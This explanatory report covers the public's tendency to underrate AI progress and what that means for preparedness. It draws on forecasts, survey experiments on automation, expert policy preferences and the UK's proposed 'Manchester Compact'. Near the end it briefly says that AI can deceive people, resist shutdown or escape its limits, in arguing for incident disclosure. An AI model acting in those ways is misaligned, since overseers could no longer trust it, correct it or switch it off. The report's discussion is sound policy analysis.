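A small error rate can be very noticeable to a heavy user. If a model gets 97 per cent of such questions right and its errors are independent, a person who asks 20 of them a day will see at least one error on about 46 per cent of days. In practice the share should be lower, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had got wrong. Someone who never uploads pictures would also see fewer errors, because visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers and extra reasoning helped much less there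 than with text.

Someone who sees a model miscount the mugs would be right to conclude that it can't be trusted to count them every time, but wrong to conclude that it can't count them, since the best models all succeeded within a few attempts. The unreliability matters more than the ability to anyone who wants to leave the model working alone. Company announcements usually report a model's best results, while users remember its worst, so companies and users can both describe the same model accurately and still disagree about how good it is.

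### What changed Dwarkesh Patel's mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has documented a large change of mind about AI. In July 2025 he gave a 60 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040, according to notes from the Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

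Patel attributes the change to three months of debates and to AI's progress in mathematics. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, why models that knew so much about many fields never connected ideas to make discoveries. By autumn 2026, models were making such discoveries in mathematics, where a computer or an expert can check the result. Patel thinks AI research is similar, because researchers can measure whether a change improves a model, for example by testing how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. If AI becomes good at this research, it could make AI better at everything else.

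The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI companies care less about new theory than mathematicians do. Cindy Wu argues that the hard part of AI research is choosing what to measure, since a model can raise its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. Patel's examples of good measures only partly answer her, because nobody has shown that improving on them would lead to competence in every field.

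A reader called Jim asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI all day, because "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that current models are worse than humans at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job. So the two largely agree about what AI can do at work today. Patel also uses AI every day, but changed the forecast because of AI's results in mathematics, which most users never see.

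Others have seen the same results and still expect slower progress. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than a 50 per cent chance that, before 2029, an explosion of AI progress will produce machines more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

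## What underrating machines means for public preparedness

People who underrate machines may prepare for them too late. This is the main practical reason to care about the mistake, and the argument behind it runs as follows:

1. Preparing for more capable machines takes years.
2. People prepare for what they expect.
3. Many people expect machines to gain new abilities later than they do.
4. Many people will therefore still be unprepared when those abilities arrive.

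Forecasts that put AI milestones too late are easy to find. In spring 2026, the public's median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks at 80 per cent success was 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI has either passed that mark already or will probably pass it within months. It is less certain that such forecasts leave the public worse prepared, because some preparations are quick and people often don't act on what they expect.

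### How much time a late forecast costs

Suppose that preparing for an ability takes k years. Machines gain the ability in year T, but people expect it in a later year, E, and plan to start preparing k years before that. If they haven't started by T, the machines' success gives them a reason to start at once, though they may need another n years to notice it or believe it. The number of years they spend unprepared is then

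G = min(E − T, k + n)

which means whichever of the two quantities is smaller.

If a country forecasts a machine ability ten years too late, takes one year to accept that it must retrain its teachers, and needs four more to do it, it will be unprepared for five years. A bank with the same forecast that notices the need within a month and changes its security checks in three more will be unprepared for four months. Good forecasts therefore matter most when preparation is slow. When it is quick, it is enough to notice promptly what machines can do. Underrating the pace of progress makes people expect an ability later, while underrating ability, or discounting what machines have done, makes them take longer to notice it.

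Governments can change their minds about AI faster than they can finish preparing for it. Shortly before Andy Burnham became British prime minister in July 2026, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham did not see AI as a priority in itself. By the end of November, Burnham had promised to put it at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The change took less than five months, but the agreement he wants can't come before 2027.

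Lead times can change, however. In July Burnham's government set up a taskforce to bring AI into public services. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* cites the Vaccines Taskforce as proof that a unit answering directly to the prime minister can achieve a lot. The comparison is encouraging, but everybody could already see the pandemic when that unit started work.

Some help also works after people have lost their jobs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites a study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The programme shortened unemployment by about four months on average, raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000 and paid for itself. Workers who hadn't expected to lose their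 jobs could still recover some of what they had lost, as long as there were other jobs to train for.

### Do people act on what they learn?

If people prepare for what they expect, changing their expectations should change their plans. Several research teams have tested this by giving information to randomly chosen participants and comparing them with the rest.

The clearest support comes from *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023). In its representative survey, people underestimated how easily machines could take over their occupation, and those in the most exposed occupations underestimated it most. Learning the actual estimate made people more worried about their future at work and more willing to take further training. In highly exposed occupations, willingness rose by five percentage points.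 This is a small effect, and people who say they are willing to train may not complete a course.

Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh found a different reaction, described in Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023). Fear of automation led workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union, but not to learn new skills or change occupation. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), which applies the same kind of experiment to employers, likewise describes the effect on retraining plans as limited. Joining a union is also a form of preparation, which experimenters will miss if they ask only about training. It is a sensible choice for somebody who thinks bargaining will protect their job better than training would.

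Baobao Zhang, who also worked on the 2019 survey of what Americans expected from AI, ran three experiments that year on whether awareness of automation changes policy preferences. Making people more aware of it neither increased their support for policies that would prepare workers nor softened their opposition to globalisation, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs. *Misattributed Blame* argues that many people whom automation threatens blame globalisation instead, and so demand policies that do little to help them. They may have noticed that their jobs are less secure and be wrong only about the cause.

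Anil Menon and Zhang later tested the effect of timing directly in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast. People given earlier dates were generally no more worried than those given later ones, and no more willing to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any of the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences. In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

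This is the strongest evidence against the idea that people would demand preparation if they knew how soon machines were coming, but it can't rule out small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and chance could produce a difference of five or six percentage points between two of them on a yes-or-no question. An effect as large as the one Lergetporer and colleagues found on training could therefore have been missed.

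An average can also stay the same while people's views change in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans and found that most saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, though only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Reading scientific findings on the likely effects made people less worried. It also changed which policies they wanted, in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs.

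Worry about technology doesn't reliably lead people to support preparation. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, found that people who were concerned about technology at work wanted governments to slow it down, but showed little sign of wanting more compensation for workers who lost out.

All these experiments were about jobs, and most measured opinions or intentions soon after people had read a short text. Years of news, or watching a colleague lose work to a machine, could have a much larger effect. But the experiments show that a campaign to correct people's estimates of AI would not be enough to prepare them.

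### What experts and the public would do

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public what AI would do to the American economy and how government should respond. The table shows the share of each group who wanted each policy, either as proposed or with minor changes.

| Policy | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
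|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| A government job for anyone who wants one | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

Economists and the public both supported retraining. They disagreed most about the job guarantee, which had four times as much support among the public as among economists. Economists expected it to bring more people into work than any of the other policies, so they must have opposed it for reasons other than its effect on employment. They expected a basic income to reduce the share of adults working or looking for work by about two percentage points.

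Retraining also depends heavily on how fast AI improves. A worker who spends two years learning a new occupation needs that occupation to still exist at the end. Several economists doubted that such programmes would work if AI advanced faster than people could retrain. Karger and colleagues did not specify a pace of progress when they asked about support, and the economists on average gave rapid progress by 2030 only a 14 per cent chance. If they have underrated the pace, as other forecasters did, their favourite policy is among those most likely to fail. A basic income would not depend on guessing which skills will still be useful, though it would cost far more.

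The public in this study expected progress at least as fast as the economists did, giving the rapid scenario an 18 per cent chance. These participants came from an online survey platform and completed a survey that took eight hours on average, so they were hardly typical. The economists disagreed more about how AI's abilities would affect the economy than about what those abilities would be. Their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 6 per cent if progress was rapid, only one percentage point higher than without rapid progress. Someone could estimate AI's abilities perfectly and still not know whether to expect mass unemployment.

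### Which mistake matters for which decision

A student choosing an occupation needs to know how fast machines are improving and which parts of a job they will take over. Underrating the pace can lead somebody to spend years learning work that machines will soon do for less. Overrating it also does harm, since students who believed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 warning about radiology gave up a profession that was still short of staff nine years later. Forecasts for whole occupations have been so poor that the length of the training matters as much as the forecast. A six-month course that turns out to be a mistake is much easier to abandon than ten years of medical training.

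To guard against fraud, people need to know what machines can do today. AI programs can copy a person's voice from a short recording. A grandfather who doesn't know this may send money when he hears what sounds like his granddaughter asking for help. His opinions about AI in 2040, or about whether copying a voice takes intelligence, make no difference. He can protect himself by hanging up and calling her usual number, which works however good the imitation is.

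People who plan public services must make decisions long before they know how capable AI will be. They can sometimes avoid relying on a single forecast. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the chance p of needing it satisfies

p > C/L

Suppose a backup payment system costs £10 million and would save £200 million in a serious cyberattack. The department should build it if the chance of such an attack is above 5 per cent, even if its officials think an attack unlikely. Similarly, officials who expect a machine capability to arrive late should still give weight to the chance that it arrives early.

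In November 2026 somebody attacked the computers of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham thought the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, although investigations were still under way.

Planners can also overrate AI, for example by cutting staff before the software meant to replace them works. A good program is of little use if employees ignore it. *Beliefs about Bots* cites an experiment in which radiologists gave AI's predictions too little weight. A hospital that buys such a program without training doctors to use it won't get the accuracy it paid for.

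Lawmakers need to consider a range of dates for advances in AI, because a law may stay in force for decades. They also need to know which harms come from AI. A parliament that blames imports for job losses caused by software may pass tariffs that leave the people who lost their jobs no better off.

### The case that institutions are the obstacle

Many critics of the preparedness argument accept that AI matters but doubt that public opinion is what holds preparation back. The public already wants caution. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters, and majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. According to its report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. It is easy to agree with an off switch in principle, but other polls also show support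 for government action. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans think it extremely or very important for government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say this about protecting workers. People who know more about AI's abilities are keener on regulation, but most Americans want it anyway.

So far this has led to little action. Majorities in all four groups that Karger and colleagues surveyed supported retraining, but every group thought the United States was unlikely to adopt that or any other listed policy by the end of 2026. The economists' median estimates of the chance of adoption ranged from under 1 per cent for the basic income and the job guarantee to 15 per cent for a large government programme to speed up AI. Voters also have no obvious way to express their preference, because few think either party is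 better at handling AI. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, fearing that China would gain an advantage.

Others think society will have more time to prepare than the pace of AI progress suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. For example, a program might find promising new drugs in a week, but clinical trials would still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had argued that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes endanger people.

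Software is a good test of this view, because programmers adopted AI early and no regulator has to approve most of what they write. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared programmers who used AI tools with ones who did not. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. At the top of that range, a given amount of coding led to fewer than half as many releases as before. More apps reached the app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

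*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms. It found that AI agents wrote code quickly, but people had to review it. The reviews took longer and contained more comments, and programmers had to revise a larger share of the changes. A firm that wants more software from AI therefore has to reorganise how it reviews code, and new models will not do that for it.

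If an ability takes m years to have effects, people who notice it have m more years to get ready. By the earlier formula, they are then unprepared for at most k + n − m years, or not at all if this is negative. If hospitals take ten years to adopt a program and doctors need three to learn how to use it, a forecast that is wrong by several years does little harm.

Critics also worry that exaggerated warnings reduce trust. If a school tells its pupils in 2026 that office jobs will vanish by 2028, and the jobs are still there, the pupils will be less likely to believe what it says afterwards. The experiments on information about automation don't test this, because they gave people one message and did not follow up after it had proved false.

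The evidence from software is strong, but it doesn't apply to every use of AI. A criminal who uses AI to attack a government department doesn't have to pass a code review, run a clinical trial or satisfy customers, so the delay m can be close to zero for attacks while it is ten years for the hospital. The delays may also shrink. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve some of the bottlenecks in software.

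Kapoor and colleagues don't recommend waiting, either. Once they identify a bottleneck, such as clinical trials, they would ask which parts could safely be faster. They want institutions reformed, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Reforming institutions and building resilience also take a long time, and people who expect rapid progress have the same reasons to start now.

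### Measures that could help

Public demonstrations are the most direct way to correct an underestimate of ability, but they may not make people more cautious. In an experiment in *Rage Against the Machine?*, people who had used generative AI saw more benefits in it, felt no more at risk and were less inclined to limit its use. A fair demonstration would show failures as well as successes, since people who see a program solve one hard problem tend to trust it with easier ones it can't solve.

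Regular reports on AI's abilities would help people notice them sooner. Such reports do change specialists' minds, as METR's measurement of a single model changed Ajeya Cotra's. They may also have influenced Burnham, who made his announcement after a briefing from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The institute warned that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). But the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had happened the week before, so nobody can tell how much the briefing influenced him. To be useful to ordinary readers, a report would need to cover the models most people use as well as the best ones.

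Companies and governments could also disclose incidents in which AI caused harm or escaped its limits. This would fill a gap, because fewer Americans know that AI can deceive people or resist shutdown than know that it can translate. A British bill would require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. It would not yet cover government services, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should. But people who hear only about incidents will learn what AI does badly or dangerously and nothing about its ordinary work.

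Plans with measured triggers avoid the need to agree on a date. American unemployment law already works this way, extending benefits automatically in states where unemployment passes set levels. For AI, the trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the preparation. If a time horizon doubles every d months and a plan takes k months to carry out, officials who want to be ready when the horizon reaches H should start when it reaches

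H/2^(k/d)

Suppose a government needs 12 months to set up a retraining service and wants it ready by the time AI can complete 40-hour tasks at 80 per cent success. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, as it did until early 2025, the government should start when AI can complete tasks of about 12 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, the government should start at about four hours, which AI has probably already passed. If the government planned on the older trend but the faster one held, it would have only about six months to set up the service.

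A single benchmark would be a poor trigger for a retraining programme, because the best estimates of time horizons could be wrong by a factor of two and the tasks are tidier than real work. It would be safer to combine it with measures of AI's effects, such as the number of people losing jobs in exposed occupations. These are closer to what the government cares about, but they change later and leave less time to respond. No government has yet used AI time horizons to trigger a retraining programme, so there is no record of how well this works.

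The British proposal of 30 November 2026 includes several of these measures. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should be used for purposes such as science and medicine and kept from people who would misuse it.

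Burnham's office justified the proposal by saying that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected". Some forecasts, including *AI 2027*, had predicted even faster progress. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Until then, the guardrails are statements of principle that don't specify which results would oblige a developer or a government to act.
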